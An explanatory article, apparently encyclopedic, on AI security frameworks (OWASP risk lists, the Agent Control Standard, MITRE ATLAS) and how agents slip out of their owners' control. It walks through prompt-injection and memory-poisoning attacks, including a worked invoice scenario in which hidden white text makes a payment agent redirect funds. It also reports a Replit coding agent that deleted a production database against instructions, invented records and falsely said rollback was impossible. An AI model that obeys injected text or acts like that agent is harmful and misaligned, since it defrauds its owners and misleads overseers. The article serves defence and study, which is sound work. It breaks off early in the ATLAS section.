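# AI security frameworks and the loss of control over AI applications

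## How a security failure takes an AI application out of its owner's control

An AI application is software in which a model's output determines what the software shows, decides or does. Spam filters and the chat windows on bank websites are examples. Organisations have built many recent AI applications around large language models, which take in text and produce text, and have given them permission to read mail, query databases, run code and move money. AI security frameworks are the lists, standards, laws and design rules that public bodies, standards organisations and groups of practitioners have written to keep such applications within what their owners authorised. An owner loses control of an application when its behaviour or decisions no longer follow what the organisation running it authorised. Someone else may then be making the decisions, or no one may be. The result can be as ordinary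 as a payment to the wrong bank account.

### Agents, tools and the harness

An agent is an AI application that plans over several steps and acts through tools, which are functions it can call, for example to send an email or query a database. The harness is the ordinary software that feeds text to the model, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2026, similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. It adds that such systems can run with little or no human oversight.

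*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the cycle of a tool call. The harness gives the model descriptions of the available tools. The model then produces structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, where it can influence the next step. Even when a call moves money, the model only writes the request, and ordinary software with ordinary credentials carries it out.

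The natural time for a check is therefore when the model calls a tool. Surapani and colleagues argue that the model's choice of a tool should count only as a proposal, and that other software must still check it against what the human user delegated. They know of few documented deployments in which every consequential action can be reliably traced to a person, falls within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards.

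### Why a model cannot reliably separate commands from data

Language models process text as tokens, units of about a word or less. At each step the harness joins the owner's standing instructions, the user's request, any retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Prompt injection exploits this arrangement with text that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the text arrives inside a document, web page or tool result, so the attacker needs no access to the application.

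Security engineers had seen a similar problem in SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a carelessly written website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they send the command with a placeholder and send the visitor's text separately. The database engine parses the command without the visitor's text, so it treats that text as a string of characters whatever it contains.

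In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why this remedy does not carry over to language models. A database engine already handles instructions and data by different mechanisms, and the fix enforces that separation. Inside a language model there is no such separation, "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour its owner's instructions, or marking some passages as data, overlays the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

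Developers wrap text in role labels that mark whether it comes from the user or from a tool. The model is meant to treat a tool's output as information, not as commands. An outsider who writes a web page cannot forge these labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels hold inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. In three of the models, the classifier assigned that text to the user with a probability of between 79 and 88%. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where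 the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

An older paper offers a way to measure the same weakness from outside. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave models a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and slipped an unrelated question into the material: what is a group of crows called? If the word "murder" turns up in the answer, the model has executed the question when it should have processed it. Their score takes all the cases in which the tell-tale word appears when the question sits among the instructions, and counts the share in which the word does *not* appear when the question sits in the data:

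separation score = (cases where the word appears only when the question is an instruction) / (all cases where it appears when the question is an instruction)

A model that kept instructions and data perfectly separate would score 1, and one that ran them together would score near 0. None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested achieved high separation, and the usual fixes either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models and their scores are long out of date, but the definition is still a clear statement of what a solution would have to achieve.

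David C judges that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats stronger separation between instructions and data as an open research direction. Its candidates include blocks of data that the model cannot execute and outside software that decides which content may authorise an action. The survey considers today's delimiters, labels and warnings useful engineering, but says they create no hard security boundary. An owner deploying an agent today therefore has to assume that text from outside can steer it.

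### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has tools to open attachments, look up purchase orders, edit supplier records, and send payments. The payment tool takes a supplier's name and an amount, and sends the money to the bank account on that supplier's record. On Friday the finance manager asks the agent to pay each of the week's invoices that matches a purchase order.

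One invoice, for €18,400, comes from the timber supplier's mailbox, which a fraudster has broken into. The PDF looks normal, but it contains a line of white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts system must record the new account number before paying.

1. The harness gives the model the company's standing instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and the manager's request. The model produces a call to open the attachment.
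2. The harness extracts the text of the PDF and adds it to the model's input. Text extraction ignores colour, so the white line goes in with the rest. This is the injection.
3. The model looks up the purchase order, and the amount matches. Its next output is a call to edit the supplier's record and enter the new account number. The harness checks that the call is well formed and that the agent's credential permits edits. Both hold, so the harness changes the record.
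4. The model calls the payment tool for €18,400. The bank recognises the company's credential and moves the money to the fraudster.
5. The model reports to the manager that it has paid six invoices, all matched to purchase orders.

Every check passed, and the bank was right that the order came from the furniture maker. The fraudster stole none of the company's passwords and exploited no bug in its code. The company lost control at step 3, when the choice of where to send the money passed to whoever wrote the white line. A filter might have caught that line, but filtering is difficult here because every honest invoice is also a request to pay a stated sum to a stated account, and an agent that ignored all requests in documents could not do this work.

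The loss was possible because the application had permission to edit supplier records. Without that permission, even if the injection still made the model produce the call at step 3, the harness would refuse it and the payment would go to the account that a member of staff registered. If the payment tool had accepted any account number, the edit permission would not have mattered, and the unrestricted payment tool would have been the fault. The company broke the rule that security people call *least privilege*, under which a user, program or agent gets only the access that its task requires. An AI application with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires has *excessive agency*, one of the risk categories that OWASP, a security community, publishes. David C suggests estimating the exposure by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and taking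 the worst case.

Ordinary permission systems make this mistake easy. Surapani and colleagues point out that a typical delegated credential carries a scope such as "may send email" but doesn't record the task, the permitted recipient or the person the agent is acting for. The furniture maker's credential let the agent edit records but didn't limit the edits to changes that the finance manager had asked for.

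The same thing can happen without a fraudster. Zverev and colleagues show an email assistant, built on a small model from 2024, that was asked only to summarise some messages. One message, from a colleague planning a team event, asked its reader to send back a confirmation. The request was harmless and plainly meant for the human reader, but the assistant sent the confirmation itself.

### Poisoning, compromised components and borrowed authority

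An injection of this kind may last only as long as the task that brought it in. *Poisoning* lasts longer, because it tampers with training data, a model, a document store or an agent's memory to change later behaviour. If the white line had included an instruction to save the new account number in the agent's long-term notes, the furniture maker's agent could have paid the fraudster again the next month. That month's invoice would have been clean, so searching it would have revealed nothing. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes memory poisoning as slow manipulation that works because agents keep corrupted context and continue to act on it. The owner has even less control over poisoning during training. It can give a model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and a company that rents the model is unlikely to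 find it through ordinary use.

Attackers can also compromise a component that the agent depends on. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an article on OWASP's 2026 survey of agent security, describes an attack on LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach their models. An attack bot obtained the token that LiteLLM's maintainers used to publish updates and in March 2026 released two versions with a backdoor. They stayed on the public package index for three hours, during which users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times. Another tool, postmark-mcp, had fifteen clean versions before a release added a single line that sent data out. Agents are also exposed in a way that older software is not, because a model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that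 an attacker who poisons a tool's documentation can steer the agent towards a malicious tool. In its reply to NIST's request, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named the tool supply chain, prompt injection and persistent memory poisoning as attack surfaces specific to agents.

The remaining way an owner can lose control is through credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the case in which an attacker steals a token from an agent or tool and uses it from somewhere else. Many common tokens work for anyone who holds them, so the service receiving the token cannot distinguish the thief from the agent. The problem is harder to see when nothing is stolen and a program uses its own authority for someone who has none.

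*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, gave this problem its name. At a company that rented out time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler write to that file because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but could not specify which it was using. He proposed giving the program a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would then have had no capability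 for it to pass to the compiler.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restates the problem for agents. An employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may, because it does administrative work there. If R is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, the fault is that

(user, database) ∉ R while (agent, database) ∈ R

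and the agent runs the query on its own authority. *Delegation Without Trust* uses the term for a different culprit, the author of injected text, which makes the invoice agent a confused deputy too: the fraudster could not edit the supplier's record, and the agent did it for him.

Hardy's compiler suggests that the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was only partly right when it told NIST that indirect prompt injection has no analogue in conventional security. The misuse of a deputy's authority is decades old, and so is the advice to give deputies less of it. The new problem is that a model's instructions can come from any text it reads. Hardy could repair his system by changing how programs refer to files, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that their owners can only make the confusion rarer and its consequences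 smaller.

### Hostile input, insecure models, and harm with no attacker

On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a request for information that sorts the risks peculiar to agents by cause. The press release that followed, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists three causes: models that encounter hostile data, as in indirect prompt injection; insecure models, such as poisoned ones; and models that take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The formal notice instead groups data poisoning with hostile input and limits the second category to deliberately placed backdoors. The difference is small, but anyone who counts incidents by cause will have to choose one version and use it consistently.

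Harm with no attacker is an unusual subject for a security document. NIST's examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives and models that exhibit specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its author did not want. Help Net Security describes a case from OWASP's survey. In 2025 a coding assistant at the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records, and falsely reported that no rollback was possible. Nobody had attacked it, but an attacker with a successful injection would have used the same permissions, so restricting them would have contained the harm in either case. This is the practical reason for treating such failures together with attacks. However, filters and attack signatures do nothing where there is no hostile text, and the US incident practices of October 2026 treat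 agents that exceed their instructions as a separate problem.

NIST deliberately excluded weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, because it wanted evidence about the risks that machine learning adds. A stolen publishing token and a backdoor in an ordinary package are both old kinds of software weakness, so an owner who guarded only against NIST's three causes would still have installed the compromised version of LiteLLM.

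### Kinds of framework, and what it means for one to work

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* finds that nearly all respondents to NIST's request for information wanted it to extend its current frameworks to agents rather than start a new one. NIST's own digest, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that the established principles still apply but need adapting. The existing documents serve different purposes. A "security control" in the table is a specified protective measure, such as an access rule or a log.

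| Kind of framework | What it contains | What it could give the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | The main ways such applications fail, with advice on each | A warning that an invoice can carry instructions |
| Technique catalogue | The methods attackers use, with recorded cases | Names for the steps of the fraud, and earlier examples of them |
| Catalogue of security controls | Protective measures to select from | An access rule for supplier records and a log of every edit |
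| Standard | Requirements that an assessor can check | Something to demand of whoever sold the agent |
| Law | Duties that an authority can enforce | Obligations on the vendor or on the company itself, where the law applies |
| Design rule | A limit on what an agent may combine | No right to change bank details in an agent that reads outside mail |
| Incident guidance | What to do once an agent has gone wrong | Who stops the agent, which records to keep, whom to tell |

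Only some of these would have stopped the payment. A risk list has no effect until somebody acts on it, but a design rule that the harness enforces holds whatever the model outputs. The claim that a framework "works" is therefore ambiguous, because people use the word for at least four different achievements.

The most modest claim is that the framework *covers* the threat, meaning that it describes the failure and a measure against it. A reader can check this from the text alone, but it is not evidence that anyone has read the framework.

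A framework can also be said to work if organisations adopt it. NIST asked about adoption, including what hinders it and how mature the methods are in practice as opposed to research. Adoption is easy to overstate, because a company can hold a certificate for its processes and still run an agent that has permission to edit bank details.

A stronger claim is that the measures *withstand tests*. This is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal, which depends heavily on who is attacking. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human attackers approached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect scores on standard benchmarks. Benchmarks replay known attacks rather than *adaptive attacks*, which people design with knowledge of the defence. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes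 a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but some far more often than others, so the choice of model matters. Even a low success rate becomes a serious risk over many attempts. If each hostile document has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and a hundred hostile invoices, that is about 63%, assuming the fraudster learns nothing from the failures.

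Owners care most about whether a framework reduces incidents, which is also the hardest thing to show. It requires comparable counts of failures among organisations that do and do not follow the framework, and some reason to think that the adopters were not simply more careful already. SQL injection is an encouraging precedent. According to David C, the attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases and few sites were protected, and became rare after a decade of breaches had pushed developers towards safer defaults. Those defaults relied on a fix for the underlying flaw, and language models do not yet have such a fix.

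## The OWASP lists of risks and the Agent Control Standard

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its lists of the ten most serious security risks in particular kinds of software. Its GenAI Security Project maintains two such lists for AI. The Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM stands for large language model) reached its third edition in August 2026. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications first appeared in December 2025.

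Practitioners write both lists. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with the LLM list, and OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed to the agentic list. A review board then checked the agentic list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names the board's members, who include NIST's lead on adversarial AI, two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and staff of Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Companies that sell AI security products sponsor the project and supply some of its contributors. These companies have direct experience of the attacks, but they also profit when buyers worry about them.

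Each entry in an OWASP list describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the new edition at length, describes an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks and specifies the version of each. A company that already uses one of those frameworks can look up where an OWASP risk fits in it.

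### The two lists and the line between them

| 2026 rank | Risk for LLM applications | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
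| 4 | Supply chain | A third-party model, dataset or component is compromised | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, causes outages or lets an attacker copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a person, a program or an agent | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or tool descriptions meant only for the model | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
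| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index used to retrieve documents let attackers plant or extract text | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it | 5 |

The agentic list has its own numbering, with the prefix ASI for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

| Code | Risk for agentic applications | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
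| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker redirects the agent towards a different objective |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other agent that it relies on is malicious or compromised |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
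| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False material in stored context steers later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its intended function |

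According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads put a risk on the LLM list while the model is a component inside an application. They move the risk to the agentic list once the model becomes an actor, "with tools it can call, memory it carries between sessions" and effects further downstream.

The furniture maker's payment agent is clearly an actor in this sense, but its unnecessary permission to edit supplier records is a case of excessive agency, which is on the list for components. OWASP cross-references the two lists where they overlap. It acknowledges, as Invicti reports, that neither list gives the full picture, so anyone who runs an agent needs both.

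### Prompt injection and excessive agency

OWASP widened the prompt injection entry in 2026 to cover instructions hidden in images and audio, and injections that persist in an agent's memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the main advice, which is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. The project leads say, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." For the furniture maker, this means spending less effort on catching white text in PDFs and more on ensuring that a deceived agent cannot redirect a payment.

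In its entry on hidden context exposure, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover an agent's standing instructions and, as SC Media reports, not to rely on them as the only means of enforcing a policy. A developer who writes "never change a supplier's bank details" in those instructions also has to enforce the rule in the harness or in the accounts system.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the previous version of that entry, gives examples of small design mistakes that can cause excessive agency. One tool only needs to read a database but connects with an identity that can also change and delete records. Another should open one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. A third deletes documents without asking the user to confirm.

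OWASP recommends giving the model fewer tools, each with fewer functions and permissions. The Friday payment run did not need the record-editing tool, so the furniture maker could have removed it.

### How agents lose their goals, tools, credentials and memory

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the agentic list, gives a mechanism and an example for each risk in slides from January 2026. LatticeFlow, a firm that evaluates AI applications, gives the fullest account of the mitigations in *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which restates OWASP's advice as 41 security controls.

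In a **goal hijack**, the agent starts working towards someone else's objective. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an assistant that a user asks to summarise an email thread. The thread contains a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the assistant sends them to the attacker. The example is a variant of EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker uses prompt injection, and the hijack is the effect on the agent's plan.

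OWASP's first mitigation is to treat all natural language as untrusted, including messages from other agents. Developers should set the agent's goals and permitted actions in a version-controlled prompt and require a person to approve any changes to it. While the agent runs, a person or a policy engine (software that applies written rules to each request) should confirm any important action that departs from the original task. The owner should record what the agent normally does and set alerts for deviations.

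**Tool misuse** does not require stolen permissions. Suppose a tool accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent then deletes them and emails the summary, with the affected data, to an outsider. The harm comes from the sequence of calls, even though each call is within policy.

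OWASP recommends a written profile for every tool, stating what it may access, how often the agent may call it and which network destinations it may contact. Before any deletion, transfer or publication, a person should see a preview of the result and approve it. Tools should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access, and produce logs that nobody can alter.

A flaw in Cursor, a coding tool, shows how such a measure can backfire. Users could list commands that the agent was allowed to run without asking. Help Net Security reports that an attacker could tamper with the environment where these commands ran, so that a harmless one such as "git branch" would run the attacker's code. Because the command was on the list, the agent would run it without asking the user. A tool profile therefore has to restrict what commands can do, as well as which command names are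 allowed.

**Identity and privilege abuse** is the confused deputy problem in a chain of agents. Sotiropoulos imagines a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a handover, the token leaks to a lower-privilege agent that coordinates the work. An attacker sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. OWASP recommends a separate short-lived credential for each task and a fresh check at every privileged step. The owner should also wipe the agent's state between users and watch for permissions that an agent acquires indirectly. For the furniture maker, a task's credential might expire on Friday evening and cover only payments that match a purchase order.

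As an example of **memory and context poisoning**, Sotiropoulos cites an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and influenced its answers weeks later. He sees the risk growing because developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining them. Changes that used to happen under supervision during training now happen while the agent is running, when any document it reads may contribute to them.

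To protect an agent's memory, OWASP recommends that software scan each entry before the agent stores it, and that users' memories be kept separate. Unverified entries should expire, and saved versions should let the owner restore a clean state. OWASP also advises against feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory without validation, because the agent could then use one false statement as evidence for the next.

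The **rogue agent** entry covers agents that attackers have compromised and agents that go wrong on their own. Sotiropoulos's example is the Replit assistant that deleted a production database. He says it invented a maintenance task for itself, and quotes the company's chief executive as saying that it "hid it and lied about it". The slides also caution against interpreting such behaviour as science fiction, and point to OpenAI's research on how emphasising the need to supply answers makes models fabricate more.

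To catch rogue agents, Sotiropoulos recommends monitoring for drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and treating anomalies like signs of an insider threat. Rate limits and separation between agents restrict the damage, and regular attack exercises test these measures. At Replit, monitoring would have been little use if the alert had arrived after the deletion, but the approval step that OWASP recommends against tool misuse would have come before the deletion.

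Many of these mitigations end with a person clicking "approve", and the entry on human-agent trust shows how that can fail. In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. OWASP therefore wants the approver to see a plain risk summary written by something other than the model. At the furniture maker, the approval screen should take the old and new account numbers directly from the supplier record rather than show the agent's explanation, which the fraudster may in effect have written.

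### Least agency

The agentic list opens with OWASP's principle of *least agency*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as giving agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". HUMAN Security, a vendor, notes that OWASP pairs least agency with observability, since an owner cannot limit behaviour that nobody can see.

Least agency extends least privilege, which concerns access. An agent that pays suppliers needs permission to make payments, so least privilege leaves that permission in place. Least agency also limits how much the agent may decide without someone else's approval. The furniture maker could let the agent match invoices to orders and prepare the payments, and have the finance manager release the batch. Alternatively, the company could let the agent pay amounts below €500 on its own, but hold back larger payments and any payment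 to an account that changed within the past month.

These limits reduce the labour that the agent saves and are harder to audit than permissions. An administrator can list every permission a credential carries, but autonomy depends on how many steps an agent takes, in what order, and what it may do with the results. Two careful companies could apply least agency to the same agent and set different limits.

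### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the LLM risks by consensus among practitioners. For the new edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs reports that classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said it was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

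OWASP deliberately gave the data little weight so that one noisy year could not override practitioners' judgement. The data still changed some rankings. Misinformation rose two places because it ranked near the top in the incident record, although voters placed it near the bottom. OWASP attributes the rise to model output now often driving tool calls, which turns a wrong answer into a wrong action. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, supported by both the votes and the incident record.

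Prompt injection produced the strangest result. Practitioners voted it first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. It kept first place, and the stated weights do not obviously explain why. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings:

combined rank = 0.75 × (rank in the vote) + 0.25 × (rank by incidents)

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so its score would be at best 0.75 + 2.75 = 3.5. Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree only on sensitive information disclosure. If both put it second, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP may have used vote totals instead of ranks, and a large enough margin in the vote could then have kept prompt injection on top. Otherwise, the project leaders must have made an exception. According to Invicti, prompt injection keeps its position mainly because of OWASP's explanation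 for its low incident count, so that explanation needs to be sound.

### Is prompt injection rare in the record because defences work?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defence effect". It argues that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the count understates the risk. This is possible, since a threat can be serious even when good defences keep incidents rare.

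But under this argument, no incident count could undermine the ranking. A high count would have confirmed that injection is the leading risk, and OWASP takes a low count as a sign of heavy spending against it. Showing that defences lowered the count would require knowing how many attacks they blocked, which a database of successful exploits and known flaws does not record. The explanation should also apply to other risks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in the same incident record even though companies also work hard to prevent data leaks.

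Tests of agents also fit the explanation badly. No model withstood every attack in the contest that NIST described. If defences are keeping attacks down in practice, they must be mostly in the software around the models, and OWASP's incident count cannot show whether that software contains them.

The alternative explanation is that public databases record these attacks poorly. A vulnerability database lists flaws in named products, usually so that users can install a fix. The furniture maker's loss involved no such flaw. The company would report it to its bank and the police as invoice fraud, and might never find the white line. Even when an attack is well documented, such as an injected instruction that makes an assistant leak a mailbox, one classifier may file it under prompt injection and another under information disclosure.

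OWASP's work gives this explanation some support. In June 2026, two months before the LLM list, the same project published version 2.01 of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. This edition draws on published vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports, whereas the previous year's catalogued plausible threats. It maps prompt injection to six of the ten agentic risks, and Help Net Security describes injection as the technique that links most of the incidents. Injection is therefore prominent in OWASP's account of how attacks on agents happen, although classifiers rarely assign incidents to it when they sort a large set into ten categories.

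The mapping is not conclusive, because it shows how many kinds of failure injection can cause, not how often it causes them. The report also concentrates on agents, while the August data cover all LLM applications. Still, the report found injection in much the same kind of public record, which suggests that the records often exist but their labels hide the cause. This seems more likely than defences working well enough to push the top risk out of the top ten. OWASP could test this explanation by labelling a sample of the 6,639 incidents twice, once by how the attacker got in and once by what harm followed.

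Invicti says that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". But if the counts are low because the records are faulty, an owner deciding what to do next cannot use them to judge whether any company's defences work.

The June report's other figures also need careful interpretation. Of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents. The projects with the most security advisories (published notices of flaws) were the workflow platform n8n with 57, Anthropic's Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. A high number may mean a product has many flaws, or that many people examine it and its maker discloses what they find. A project that few people examine could have flaws but no advisories.

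Seven of the projects publish updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. OWASP advises owners to lock each component to the exact version they have checked. When a component changes three times a day, owners who follow this advice will soon be running an old version, but ignoring it means running software that nobody in the company has examined.

### The Agent Control Standard

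The lists describe protective measures but contain no software that applies them. OWASP moved closer to enforcement in September 2026, when it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation (OWASP, 2026). According to Business Wire, Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity were coordinating the work when it launched. Bargury co-created the standard and also sat on the review board for the agentic list. The specification has an open-source licence.

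Its central device is the *hook*, a point at which the agent's software pauses before an action and requests a decision from another program. According to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, this can happen when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The deciding program, called the Guardian Agent, can allow, deny or modify the action. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the control plane for AI agents* adds two more options, asking about the action or deferring it. Many agent products already have their own hooks. The standard gives them a common form, so that a company can write a rule once and apply it to agents from different makers.

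At the furniture maker, a hook would fire when the model produced the call to edit the supplier's record:

1. The harness pauses and sends the Guardian Agent the name of the tool, the new account number, the identity behind the request and the earlier steps of the task.
2. The Guardian Agent applies the company's rule that no bank details may change during a task that has opened outside mail.
3. It returns "deny", and the harness does not run the call.
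4. The payment goes to the old account, and a member of staff finds a record of the refused change.

All of this depends on the company writing a sensible rule for step 2. The standard specifies how to request and return a decision, but it cannot supply the policy. The choice of Guardian Agent also matters. A program that checks fixed rules will refuse the edit however persuasive the invoice is, but a language model that reads the earlier steps will also read the white line and could be persuaded by it.

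Another part of the standard, on tracing, extends two existing formats for event records, OpenTelemetry and OCSF, so that a security team can follow an action back through several agents to the request that started it. The remaining part is an *agent bill of materials*, an inventory of the models, tools, software versions and services that an agent uses and the data it can reach. The inventory has to change as the agent loads new components. After the LiteLLM compromise, a company with such inventories could have searched them for the two bad versions.

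Much of this has not been built yet. *Agent Control Standard*, a copy of the project's README, labels version 0.1 a public preview, which contains documentation, definitions, event formats and requirements for the bill of materials. The developers plan to release working instrumentation and a sample Guardian Agent in version 1, and the software that produces the bill of materials in version 2. Version 3 would extend MCP and A2A, the common protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, to support denials and modifications, and would add a working agent that supports both. A company that wants the refusal in step 3 today therefore has to build it or rely on a vendor's own hooks.

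Buyers should also check which ACS a vendor means. Microsoft has published an Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose.

### No pass mark

The OWASP lists set no thresholds that an application must meet. They recommend least privilege, for example, but do not say how many permissions are too many for a payment agent. A company therefore cannot comply with either list the way it can comply with a law or an auditable standard. When OWASP launched the agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an "Adoption Challenge" that would offer participants recognition and certification, but the announcement included no criteria for earning either.

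Vendors have published their own assessments. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* maps the company's agent toolkit to OWASP's list of agentic risks and states that the mapping is an internal self-assessment, not a certification. It counts eleven risks, although OWASP published ten.

LatticeFlow also attaches tests to the risks, including a set for agents that run on Anthropic's managed platform. One test checks whether the agent's standing instructions tell it to treat natural-language input as untrusted. A developer can pass it by adding a sentence to the prompt, but the model may still obey instructions hidden in white text. Another test checks whether tool outputs are validated. Every agent on the platform fails it because, according to LatticeFlow, the platform has no way to add such validation. The furniture maker could pass the first test without removing its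 agent's editing tool, and it would fail the second even if it removed the tool.

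## MITRE ATLAS and the EchoLeak attack

MITRE ATLAS (the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue that describes attacks on AI systems step by step. OWASP's lists name the risks but contain little about the order of an attacker's steps. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. ATLAS uses the same format as MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, which describes how intruders break into ordinary company networks and what they do once inside.

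### Tactics, techniques and case studies

ATLAS is laid out as a matrix. Each column is a *tactic*, an attacker's goal at some stage, such as gaining a foothold or getting data out. The column lists *techniques*, the means of reaching that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques. Every entry has an identifying number. For example, AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection, and AML.T0051.001 is its indirect form. ATLAS also contains *mitigations*, which are measures that may counter particular techniques, and *case studies*, which break down an attack into the techniques it used.

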